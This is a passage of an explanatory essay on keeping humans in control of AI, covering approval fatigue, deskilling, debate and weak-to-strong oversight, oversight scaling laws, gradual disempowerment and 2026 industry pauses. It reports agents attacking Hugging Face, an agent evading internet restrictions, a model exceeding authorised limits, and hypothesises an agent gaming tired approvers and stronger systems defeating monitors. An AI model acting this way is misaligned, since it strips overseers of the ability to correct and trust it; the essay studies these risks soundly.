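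*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers face more and larger code changes, which can tire them and lead them to review superficially or not at all. One company, StrongDM, has given up human code review and forbids it in its instructions to agents. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that in war, AI can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds, which leaves little time for a human to exercise control.

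### Approving without looking

Many AI agents ask their users for permission before they take certain actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users approve so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention. Users also take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code that passes its tests is correct.

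Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent gives people less practice at the thinking that supervision requires. Some of the evidence in their position paper is weak, such as users' own accounts of losing concentration and early findings that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. Neither measures how many dangerous actions a tired supervisor would let through.

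Bad supervision could also make the agents worse. Suppose a tired supervisor approves any plan with a confident summary. If the developer counts her approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent will learn to write confident summaries. These are easier to skim, so she reads even less, and her next approvals reinforce the habit. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it. It would make the system harder to direct as well as less safe, because the approvals meant to guide it would no longer reflect what people wanted.

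One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users of a search engine judge a document, whereas users of an agent have to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This difference shows only that adapting will be harder. People might adapt by approving fewer individual actions and putting more effort into limiting what an agent can do without permission.

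Mitchell and colleagues propose limits of this kind, along with many other remedies. For example, a supervisor could record her own decision before she sees the agent's, or take turns with a colleague. Employers could stop rewarding her for how much work she approves. These measures take time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

Employers could also plant errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them, much as the hospital could slip bad plans into a simulated caseload. They would need a lot of planted errors. If a supervisor misses a proportion m of all errors, her chance of catching n in a row is

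(1 − m)<sup>n</sup>

A supervisor who misses 14 per cent of planted errors still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row, so a perfect score on a test of 20 doesn't rule out quite poor supervision. To be similarly confident that she misses fewer than 1 per cent, her employer would need to see her catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of errors people had thought to plant. An AI system that was better than any person at the task might make mistakes that nobody at the company could invent or recognise.

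### Losing the skill to supervise

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI.

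If the AI caused the whole difference, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when working without AI, which might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

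The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they supervised it. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas by herself will probably notice fewer that the AI misses, but researchers would need to test that separately. If the AI finds more adenomas than she ever did and never breaks down, her patients may be better off even though she has lost some skill. The loss matters most if she is there to guard against the AI's failures.

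Airlines have had this problem for decades, and they encourage pilots to fly by hand sometimes to keep up their skills, as The Straits Times notes. Hospitals could have doctors practice without AI, but patients could be harmed if a doctor missed something. Simulated cases would avoid this risk, though doctors might concentrate harder on a test than at the end of a long day.

Practice of this kind preserves skills that people already have, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that beginners who use AI from the start may never acquire them. Narayanan tries to master a task himself before he uses AI for it, and says that if he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he has left too much to AI. A professor can choose to work this way, but a junior programmer whose employer counts her accepted changes may not be able to. She is one of the people who would be supervising the agents in twenty years.

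### Helping weak judges supervise strong systems

Even an alert and well-trained supervisor may be unable to check work that is beyond her. Researchers in "scalable oversight" look for ways a weaker judge, human or AI, could supervise a stronger system. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, since checking a criticism is often easier than coming up with it.

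Suppose an AI recommends a treatment based on a 1,000-step calculation, and one step is wrong. A doctor can't check every step. A second AI claims that the result is already wrong by step 500, and the first AI has to defend the first 500 steps. If the two systems keep halving the disputed section, they reach a single step after about ten rounds, and the doctor has to check only that step.

Debate between two AIs works if the honest one can find the other's mistake. But a dishonest AI might construct an argument whose flaw neither system could find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents rules that let the honest side win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in its parts do not overturn its conclusion.

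Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but they saw the arguments and some verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time with a debate and 48 per cent without one.

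These judges could understand the story but lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the right passage. People who supervise a far more intelligent system might lack the ability to understand its work. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Debate worked better than hearing from a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer, but on these tasks it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer without help.

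Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers and hope that it learns what the supervisor meant, without copying the mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), with a small language model in the role of the human supervisor. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

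(P<sub>trained</sub> − P<sub>weak</sub>) / (P<sub>strong</sub> − P<sub>weak</sub>)

P<sub>weak</sub> is the supervisor's accuracy, P<sub>trained</sub> is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's answers, and P<sub>strong</sub> is its accuracy after training on correct answers. If these were 60, 75 and 90 per cent, the strong model would have recovered half the gap between P<sub>weak</sub> and P<sub>strong</sub>.

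The strong models consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4 (2023). When the training method favoured GPT-4's own confident answers over its supervisor's, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. But when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. This is discouraging for the steering role, because this task was the closest to learning what people want.

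The experiment also differs from the situation it is meant to represent. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a strong model may imitate people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because it was trained on so much human writing. They also needed the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap they had recovered, and nobody would have those answers for a task beyond human ability.

### What happens as the gap grows

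In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues asked how the chance of successful supervision changes as the system becomes stronger than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side supervises and the other tries to get past it. They described ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If a player's rating is d points below an opponent's, the expected score is

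1 / (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>)

A player who is 400 points weaker should therefore score about 9 per cent. Engels and colleagues found that the disadvantage differed between games, because an increase in general ability did not help both sides equally. They also modelled a chain in which people or trusted models supervise a slightly stronger system, which then supervises a stronger one. They calculated these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

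| Game | Supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| A wargame | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the gap was larger. A chain of supervisors can make each step smaller, but it then needs more steps. If each step worked 80 per cent of the time, a chain of three would work only 51 per cent of the time, because a failure at one step can spoil every step above it.

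These games assume that the stronger system is trying to defeat its supervisor, which an aligned system would not do. The figures therefore don't estimate how often ordinary supervision fails, but they are a reason not to rely on supervision alone if alignment has failed. The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people could rely on it in that case. Narayanan replies that people will improve too, because AI is a tool that makes its users more capable. That helps only if people using AI continue to outperform AI working alone, and they did not in many of the experiments where the human partner was less accurate than the AI.

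Using AI to supervise AI has another weakness, which a rating gap does not measure. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models like themselves. The software company's AI reviewers may therefore have been least likely to notice the kinds of mistakes AI programmers made. A human reviewer might catch some of these, but only if she had time to read the code.

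### Wants that people have no concepts for

All these methods assume that a supervisor knows what a good result is, even if she can't easily tell whether the system has produced one. The philosopher and computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, questions that assumption. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that people have never imagined and that their concepts do not fit. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he imagines ants that have somehow managed to align humans with their own interests. He assumes that the alignment works and asks whether the ants should be pleased with it. He tells the story in seven versions:

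| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies and the humans have no idea why |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them next to colonies |
| The same tasks as before, but they may study the world in their free time | They identify a fungus and let the colonies collapse |
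| Pass on information without acting | They can't explain infectious disease to an ant |
| Act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants of one planet |
| Whatever they think ants would want if ants understood what humans do | A council of humans decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

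The safest arrangements limit the humans to what ants can follow, which wastes most of the humans' abilities. The last arrangement uses all of those abilities but leaves the ants without any say. The council's members disagree about what ants would want, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

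People have an advantage over the ants because they can learn new concepts and ask for explanations. They can also state many of their aims as results they would notice, and leave the means to someone else. People in a fourteenth-century town knew nothing about bacteria, but they could have asked a more advanced visitor to stop the plague, and they would have recognised success. The patient with prostate cancer can say, without understanding the biology of his tumour, that he wants to stay continent and look after his wife.

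That is harder if the means change what the aims refer to. Suppose an AI offered the patient a treatment that would gradually replace his brain cells with artificial ones and let him live for a thousand years. He wants to survive, but he may have no settled view about whether this would count as surviving, and a better explanation of the procedure might not give him one. He could refuse anything he does not understand, but then he could miss treatments that would help him, like the ants who never got the antifungal.

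Conitzer's argument applies only to AI that is as far above people as people are above ants, and he also describes milder possibilities. AI might end up only somewhat more intelligent than people, so that with enough effort and help they could follow what it was doing, though Conitzer is sceptical of this. Or it might be vastly more intelligent but have no access to what being human is like. People would then have a role as a source of information for as long as the AI still had something to learn from them.

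### How people direct experts they cannot check

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* quotes a comparison closer to ordinary life, from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some only want to please the child in the short run, and others want the money. The child has to choose based on an interview or a work trial, without seeing a résumé or calling a former employer. Unlike the ants, the child knows roughly what a good outcome would be, but can't tell which candidate would bring it about.

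Adults are often in a similar position to the child in Cotra's story. Shareholders appoint chief executives who know far more about the business than they do, patients let surgeons operate on them, and voters choose governments without being able to check a budget. These arrangements are imperfect, but they work well enough to show that a gap in knowledge alone doesn't make it impossible to direct an expert. The child is worse off mainly because the story leaves out what adults rely on, such as rival experts, track records and liability.

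Rival experts help because one can expose another's mistakes. Cold Takes suggests that the child could have the candidates criticise each other, so that the child would only have to verify simple facts. This is the idea behind debate. It depends on the candidates not making the same mistakes and not working together against the child. If each of two advisers gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of r, the probability that both are wrong is

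p² + r p(1 − p)

If two advisers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case in 100. With a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong in about 7 cases in 100. A patient who got a wrong answer from one adviser and asked the other for a second opinion would then hear the same wrong answer about 7 times in 10. Two surgeons who trained at different hospitals may make fairly independent errors, but two copies of the same AI model do not. Agents can also cooperate without being asked, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

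In one respect, AI systems could have much better track records than any surgeon, because a developer can test a model on thousands of past cases and every copy will have the same abilities. But a track record is useful only if the future resembles the past. Developers replace their models every few months, and some decisions take years to show results. A model's good behaviour in minor matters is also weak evidence of how it would behave with great power. Cold Takes compares this to King Lear, who had to use his daughters' behaviour while he was king to predict how they would treat him after he gave up the throne.

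Liability gives experts a reason to be careful even when their clients can't tell whether they are. A careless surgeon may lose her licence or her savings. An AI system has neither, so the company that made it or the hospital that used it has to be liable instead. That could work well for a botched operation, but less well if nobody can establish what went wrong or if the damages far exceed the company's assets.

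Most of these arrangements also depend on someone else being able to check the work. A patient can't judge his surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and her licence and any case against her depend on their judgement. If no person could follow what an AI system was doing, people would have to rely on other AI systems to check its work. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* suggests how much could go wrong if those systems did not act in people's interests.

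Voters can do without some of this expertise because they can remove a government when their lives get worse, even if they don't understand why. Steering by results is crude, but people can do it without being cleverer than those they direct, as long as they can still remove them and the damage is not permanent. *What Success Might Look Like* describes a scenario in which a woman called Alice stays in control of a company and its superintelligent AI, in an economy full of other superintelligences that create value for people. It does not cover how the world might get there.

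The child in Cotra's story could make some progress by letting each candidate run one shop for a year before choosing who will run the trillion-dollar company. The shop's accounts would show who was competent, but they might not show who was honest, because a candidate who wanted to take the fortune would have good reason to run the shop honestly until they were chosen.

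## Would competition keep people involved or push them out?

An organisation that spends a long time testing AI systems before relying on them may lose customers to a rival that hands work over immediately. Supervising AI also takes time and money, so people may keep their part in decisions only where organisations that involve them can compete with those that don't. Some economists think competition will favour involving people, because cheap AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

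### What cheap predictions do to judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separate prediction (estimating what will happen) from judgement (working out how much each outcome matters). Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) gives a medical example. Machines will be cheaper and more accurate than doctors at predicting which treatment would work, but someone still has to discuss with the patient how he feels about the risks and side effects. Cheaper predictions should therefore increase demand for judgement, much as cheaper printers increase demand for ink.

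Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later qualified this claim in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which found that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less so.

Suppose a hospital has 200 tumour patients, half with aggressive tumours and half with slow-growing ones. Surgery is worth 10 points to a patient with an aggressive tumour and −14 to one with a slow-growing tumour, while monitoring is worth 0 to both. The hospital can't tell the tumours apart, so it monitors everyone. But ten patients dread living with an untreated tumour, which makes surgery worth 20 points more to them. Another ten look after someone at home, which makes surgery worth 20 points less to them. Five patients in each group have aggressive tumours. A doctor can learn about these circumstances by talking to the patients. Then an AI system becomes available that can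 identify every aggressive tumour.

| What the doctor finds out | Points gained before the AI | Points gained with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for surgery | 180 | 30 |
| Reasons against surgery | 0 | 50 |

Before the AI, a reason against surgery changed nothing, because nobody was having surgery. With the AI, such a reason matters, because the hospital would otherwise operate on five of the carers, leaving each 10 points worse off than with monitoring. Reasons for surgery now matter less, because half of the patients who dread waiting would have surgery anyway. In this example, the doctor's conversations are worth less overall once the AI arrives, but with other numbers they could be worth more.

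Judgement also takes effort, because someone has to work out what each outcome would be worth. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) finds that prediction and judgement increase each other's value only as long as judgement is not too difficult. It also shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

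"Judgement" here refers to cases where nobody can write down the objective in code. If an AI learned a patient's priorities from his conversations, some of that judgement would become prediction, and the price of that judgement would fall too.

### The value of the last human tasks

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Economists use "O-ring" to describe work in which one bad part can ruin the whole. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model such work in *O-Ring Automation* by multiplying the quality of the tasks together.

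Suppose a worker has a day to do two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it, and the result is the two qualities multiplied together. If she spends half the day on each, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.4, worse than she did, she can spend the whole day on the other, and the result rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. To take over her remaining task, a machine would have to compete with her working on it full time. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, and that forecasts based on the share of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

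Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about the whole economy. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate very quickly, but people still decide which calculation to do or which hypothesis to test. Jones calls slow tasks like these "weak links".

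Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. With two tasks, one version of their formula for total output Y is

1/Y = 1/Y<sub>1</sub> + 1/Y<sub>2</sub>

Suppose machines do task 1, people do task 2, and each produces 1 unit. Total output is 0.5, and in a competitive market half the income goes to each task. If better machines raise the output of task 1 (Y<sub>1</sub>) to 9, total output rises to 0.9 and people earn 90 per cent of it. Their income more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81, though they work no harder or better.

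The same formula shows why people may not keep that task. Output can't exceed 1 until task 2 speeds up, so developers have the most to gain from automating it, just as AI companies have the most to gain from automating the research work that people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

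The past may be a poor guide to how long those links will last. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to become obsolete, but the US economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. However, the computers of those decades could not choose a hypothesis or write a program from a vague request, and AI systems can now do both, though not always well.

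### Handing over tasks that people do better

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a company may give AI even the tasks that people do better, because every handover between AI and a person requires a check.

A company can save time by having AI do even the task a person is best at. For example, a report might involve collecting data, choosing which patients to compare, and writing up the results. AI gets these steps right 90, 70 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. Checking its work takes a person 10 minutes, and if she finds a mistake, the AI tries again and she checks again. Having AI choose the patients takes about 14 minutes of her time on average, while she could choose them herself in 6. But if she does, she also has to check the data before she starts and the writing afterwards, so she spends about 28 minutes in total. If AI does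 all three steps and she checks only the finished report, she spends about 18 minutes on average, even though the AI often has to start again.

She still has a supervising role because she checks the report. But she now sees the work at one point instead of three, and a bad choice of patients may be hard to notice in a well-written report.

Demirer and colleagues found early evidence of this pattern in data on which tasks people give to Claude. They compared similar steps in different kinds of work and found that AI was more likely to do a step where it also did the neighbouring ones. For most occupations, they had a language model work out the order of the steps, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order. Neighbouring steps may share other features that make them suitable for AI, such as digital records, so the data don't prove that companies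 are avoiding handovers.

### A role without a living wage

Companies might still employ people even if AI did every task better. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. The gains come from comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one good each country has to give up to produce another.

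Suppose an hour of AI time yields 100 analyses or 50 reviews, while an hour of human time yields 1 analysis or 4 reviews. The AI gives up two analyses for each review it does, but a person gives up only a quarter of one. If AI hours are scarce, people should do the reviewing. The table shows what a company with 10 AI hours and 100 human hours could produce if it wanted a review of every analysis.

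| Division of work | Reviewed analyses |
|---|---|
| AI does everything | 333 |
| People analyse, and AI does the rest | 367 |
| People review, and AI does the rest | 600 |

People add a lot here even though the AI reviews more than twelve times as fast, but competition from the AI limits what they can earn. If an AI hour costs 1 dollar, a review by AI costs 2 cents, so nobody would pay a person more than 8 cents for the four reviews she does in an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees her a role only if managing her costs less than that, and it doesn't guarantee her a living wage.

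Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. In his model, AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work stays with people. He suggests that hospitality and the arts may be supplementary but lists decision-making as a possible bottleneck, so the job of setting a company's direction would get no special protection from automation.

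Ricardo's argument doesn't rule this out. If people did all the reviewing in the example, the company could produce at most 400 reviewed analyses, however much AI time it had. With 1,000 AI hours, it could produce 33,600 by having AI review as well. People would still do 400 reviews, but these would be about 1 per cent of the total. In Restrepo's model, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

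He also finds that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could always leave and produce things the old way, so employers in a competitive market have to pay them at least what they would earn by leaving. Wages could still be 8 cents an hour if AI made goods so cheap that 8 cents bought more than a day's pay does now. The result applies only to total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal.

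The result also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers who left to farm the old way would need land and energy, and they might have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of these inputs, and he argues that wages and rents together would rise even if it didn't. That helps people who own land more than those who rent it.

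His title refers to what he thinks people would lose even if they were richer. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, it would make little noticeable difference. Human work would still be worth at least as much in total as before AI, but it would be only a tiny share of economic output.

### From losing work to losing influence

Losing wages would also weaken people's control over what the economy produces. Consumers influence companies by buying some products and not others, and most get their money by working. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society in this way without any AI system seizing power.

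Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But institutions also have to look after people because they can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

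The next step is that AI could end the dependence:

| | Why it depends on people now | How AI could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend their wages on the products | AI does the work, and wages shrink |
| State | People pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army and police | AI businesses provide the revenue, and machines do the administration and policing |
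| Culture | People create and spread ideas, and ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them on to each other |

States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. They need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. A ruler with an automated army would have even less reason to listen, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

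Kulveit and colleagues then argue that problems in one institution would spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to lobby against rules that would protect workers. If the government taxes those companies and pays everyone an income, people can keep buying things, but they depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on them for taxes. People could end up comfortable but with little say or, in the worse outcome, AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy until some can't afford to live.

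Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat people who see this coming and refuse to hand over decisions. A company that waits for human approval falls behind one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officials and officers risks falling behind its rivals. Suppose two companies start with equal sales. One lets AI approve its plans and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other waits for people to approve them and grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years, the slower company has 28 per cent of their combined sales, and after 50 years it has 9 per cent. AI then makes most of the decisions in the industry, even if neither company ever changed its policy.

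Competition pushes people out only if they slow a company down by more than they improve its results. A company whose reviewers prevent expensive mistakes should gain on its rivals. But a company has reason to count only the damage it has to pay for. If a review costs $100 and prevents, on average, $40 of damage to the company and $500 of damage to other people, the company saves money by dropping it. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on companies to drop human oversight that mainly protects outsiders.

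Companies may also cut too many staff because they misjudge what people contribute. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers see AI producing plausible work, conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and stop hiring. He has no new data, but he cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. AI is much better at programming now, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. A manager who cuts staff because of that mistake may not discover it until something goes wrong.

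### Could people keep control without being needed?

AI might also make it easier for people to defend their interests. If human slowness is a handicap, each person could have a fast AI system bargain and lobby for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates as one remedy. A patients' group that can't afford a lawyer to read a 2,000-page health bill could have an AI delegate read it overnight and object to the clause that cuts home care.

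AI delegates would have to be aligned with the people they represent, but that might not be enough. Even if each company's AI did exactly what the company wanted, the companies might still compete in ways that left everyone worse off, just as fishing crews who are each trying to earn a living can deplete the fish they all depend on. Delegates could help if they could negotiate agreements that people are too slow or suspicious to reach. But a delegate needs something to bargain with, and a client who has no money and whose work nobody needs may have only a vote to offer.

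People could still vote governments out, and shareholders could still dismiss boards. Kulveit and colleagues expect these rights to survive but to matter less. Politicians might rely so heavily on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says that elections would change little. On ownership, they cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

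The aristocracy and oil states are both mixed precedents. The aristocracy lost power to other people with interests of their own, and AI systems aligned with their owners would not be rivals in the same way. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. But it still needed its citizens to work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show that democracy can survive when a state needs neither. Retired people keep their votes and pensions without working, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day.

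*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that these scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could cause unrest or a fall in consumer spending, and either could interrupt that progress by reducing investment in AI. An interruption would give people time to respond, but it could itself be very harmful, and competition would resume once it was over.

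### Restraint and pressure in 2026

Leading AI companies sometimes slow down voluntarily despite competition, as several did in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

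These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks without being ruined. But each followed a failure the company could see, which could have damaged its own business if it had carried on. Gradual disempowerment would come from changes that work well for the company making them. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude led a rapidly growing share of the company's research during the same months, and none of the pauses was meant to reverse that.

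The companies have also said they can't slow down much alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy reflects the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

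On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The companies have so far promised the measure that slows them least. An agreement on pace would slow them more, and it would hold only if each company believed that the others were keeping to it.

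Governments could enforce such an agreement, but Donald Trump has refused to slow AI down. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In the same week, his government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries could use those talks to agree on limits, but by 7 October they had announced none.

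The evidence against Kulveit and colleagues would be stronger if a company kept a slow human approval step through years without an incident and didn't lose its customers to rivals that dropped theirs.

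## Can decisions be reserved for people by law or on principle?

If a company keeps a slow human approval step, a law could protect it by requiring its rivals to keep one too. Improving decisions would be enough to justify the law, but if human approval makes them worse, the law needs a justification other than accuracy. Three such justifications are that someone should answer for a decision, that the people it affects should hear the reasons for it from an equal, and that rules binding everyone should have everyone's consent.

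### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

An opinion article in The National describes a hypothetical caseworker who decides requests with the help of an AI system. One request comes from someone who missed a deadline because they were in hospital. The system applies the policy correctly and recommends refusal, and the caseworker accepts the recommendation, as she always does. The article argues that people who are refused want to know who decided and whom they can ask to reconsider, and that nobody can hold a system responsible. It concludes that a named person should be responsible for the outcome of the most important decisions, however good the system becomes.

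Answerability is a good reason to have a named person, but that person need not approve each decision. The official who chose the system or wrote the policy on late requests could answer for the refusal, and probably had more power to prevent it than the caseworker did. The applicant also needs someone who can change the result. Answerability therefore supports having a responsible official and a right of appeal more clearly than involving a person in every decision.

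In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher Danaher starts from an argument by David Estlund. If good results alone gave a government its authority, the people who knew best how to achieve them should rule. Estlund rejects such rule by experts because people should be able to understand and accept the justification for power over them. Danaher thinks the same objection applies when the better judge is an algorithm.

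Danaher argues that if a government uses an algorithm to pick which taxpayers to investigate, it must let citizens examine and challenge the factors the algorithm uses in order to treat them as moral equals. Telling them only that the algorithm finds likely tax evaders isn't enough. Such scrutiny is difficult in practice because governments keep these details secret to stop evaders getting round them, many machine-learning systems can't produce explanations of their outputs, and each algorithm may depend on several others.

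Danaher's demand for comprehension would not rule out an AI judge that gave true and complete reasons. Human judges don't always give such reasons themselves. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews experiments in which an algorithm's risk scores led judges and law students to give more weight to risk in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. People seem not to notice this effect, so a judge's written reasons would not mention it.

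One might still want the reasons for a decision to come from an equal, someone who lives under the same laws and could be tried under them. An AI system is not an equal in this sense, however well it explains itself. This seems to matter a lot when a court convicts someone of a crime, and hardly at all when a company corrects an electricity bill.

Consent matters most for the rules. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Schneier (2025) separates questions of fact from questions of justice. If an AI system were better than a doctor at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, patients would want the AI. But he thinks no single immigration policy is right, because the choice depends on what a society values. He suggests people might set the rules while machines apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

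A reader of Schneier's blog objected that once a society has decided how to add up its members' values, there is probably a best answer, which AI could find more easily than people could. That may be true, but how to add up those values is itself a question of justice. Even if an AI system could predict exactly which policy voters would choose, they would not have chosen it, just as a hospital that can predict a patient's consent has not obtained it.

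Questions of fact and justice are harder to separate in individual cases. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial needs to know how likely he is to commit a crime if released, and has to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. The experiments with risk scores suggest that a machine that only estimates the risk can still change how much risk people think justifies detention.

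### Would people accept a worse verdict from a human?

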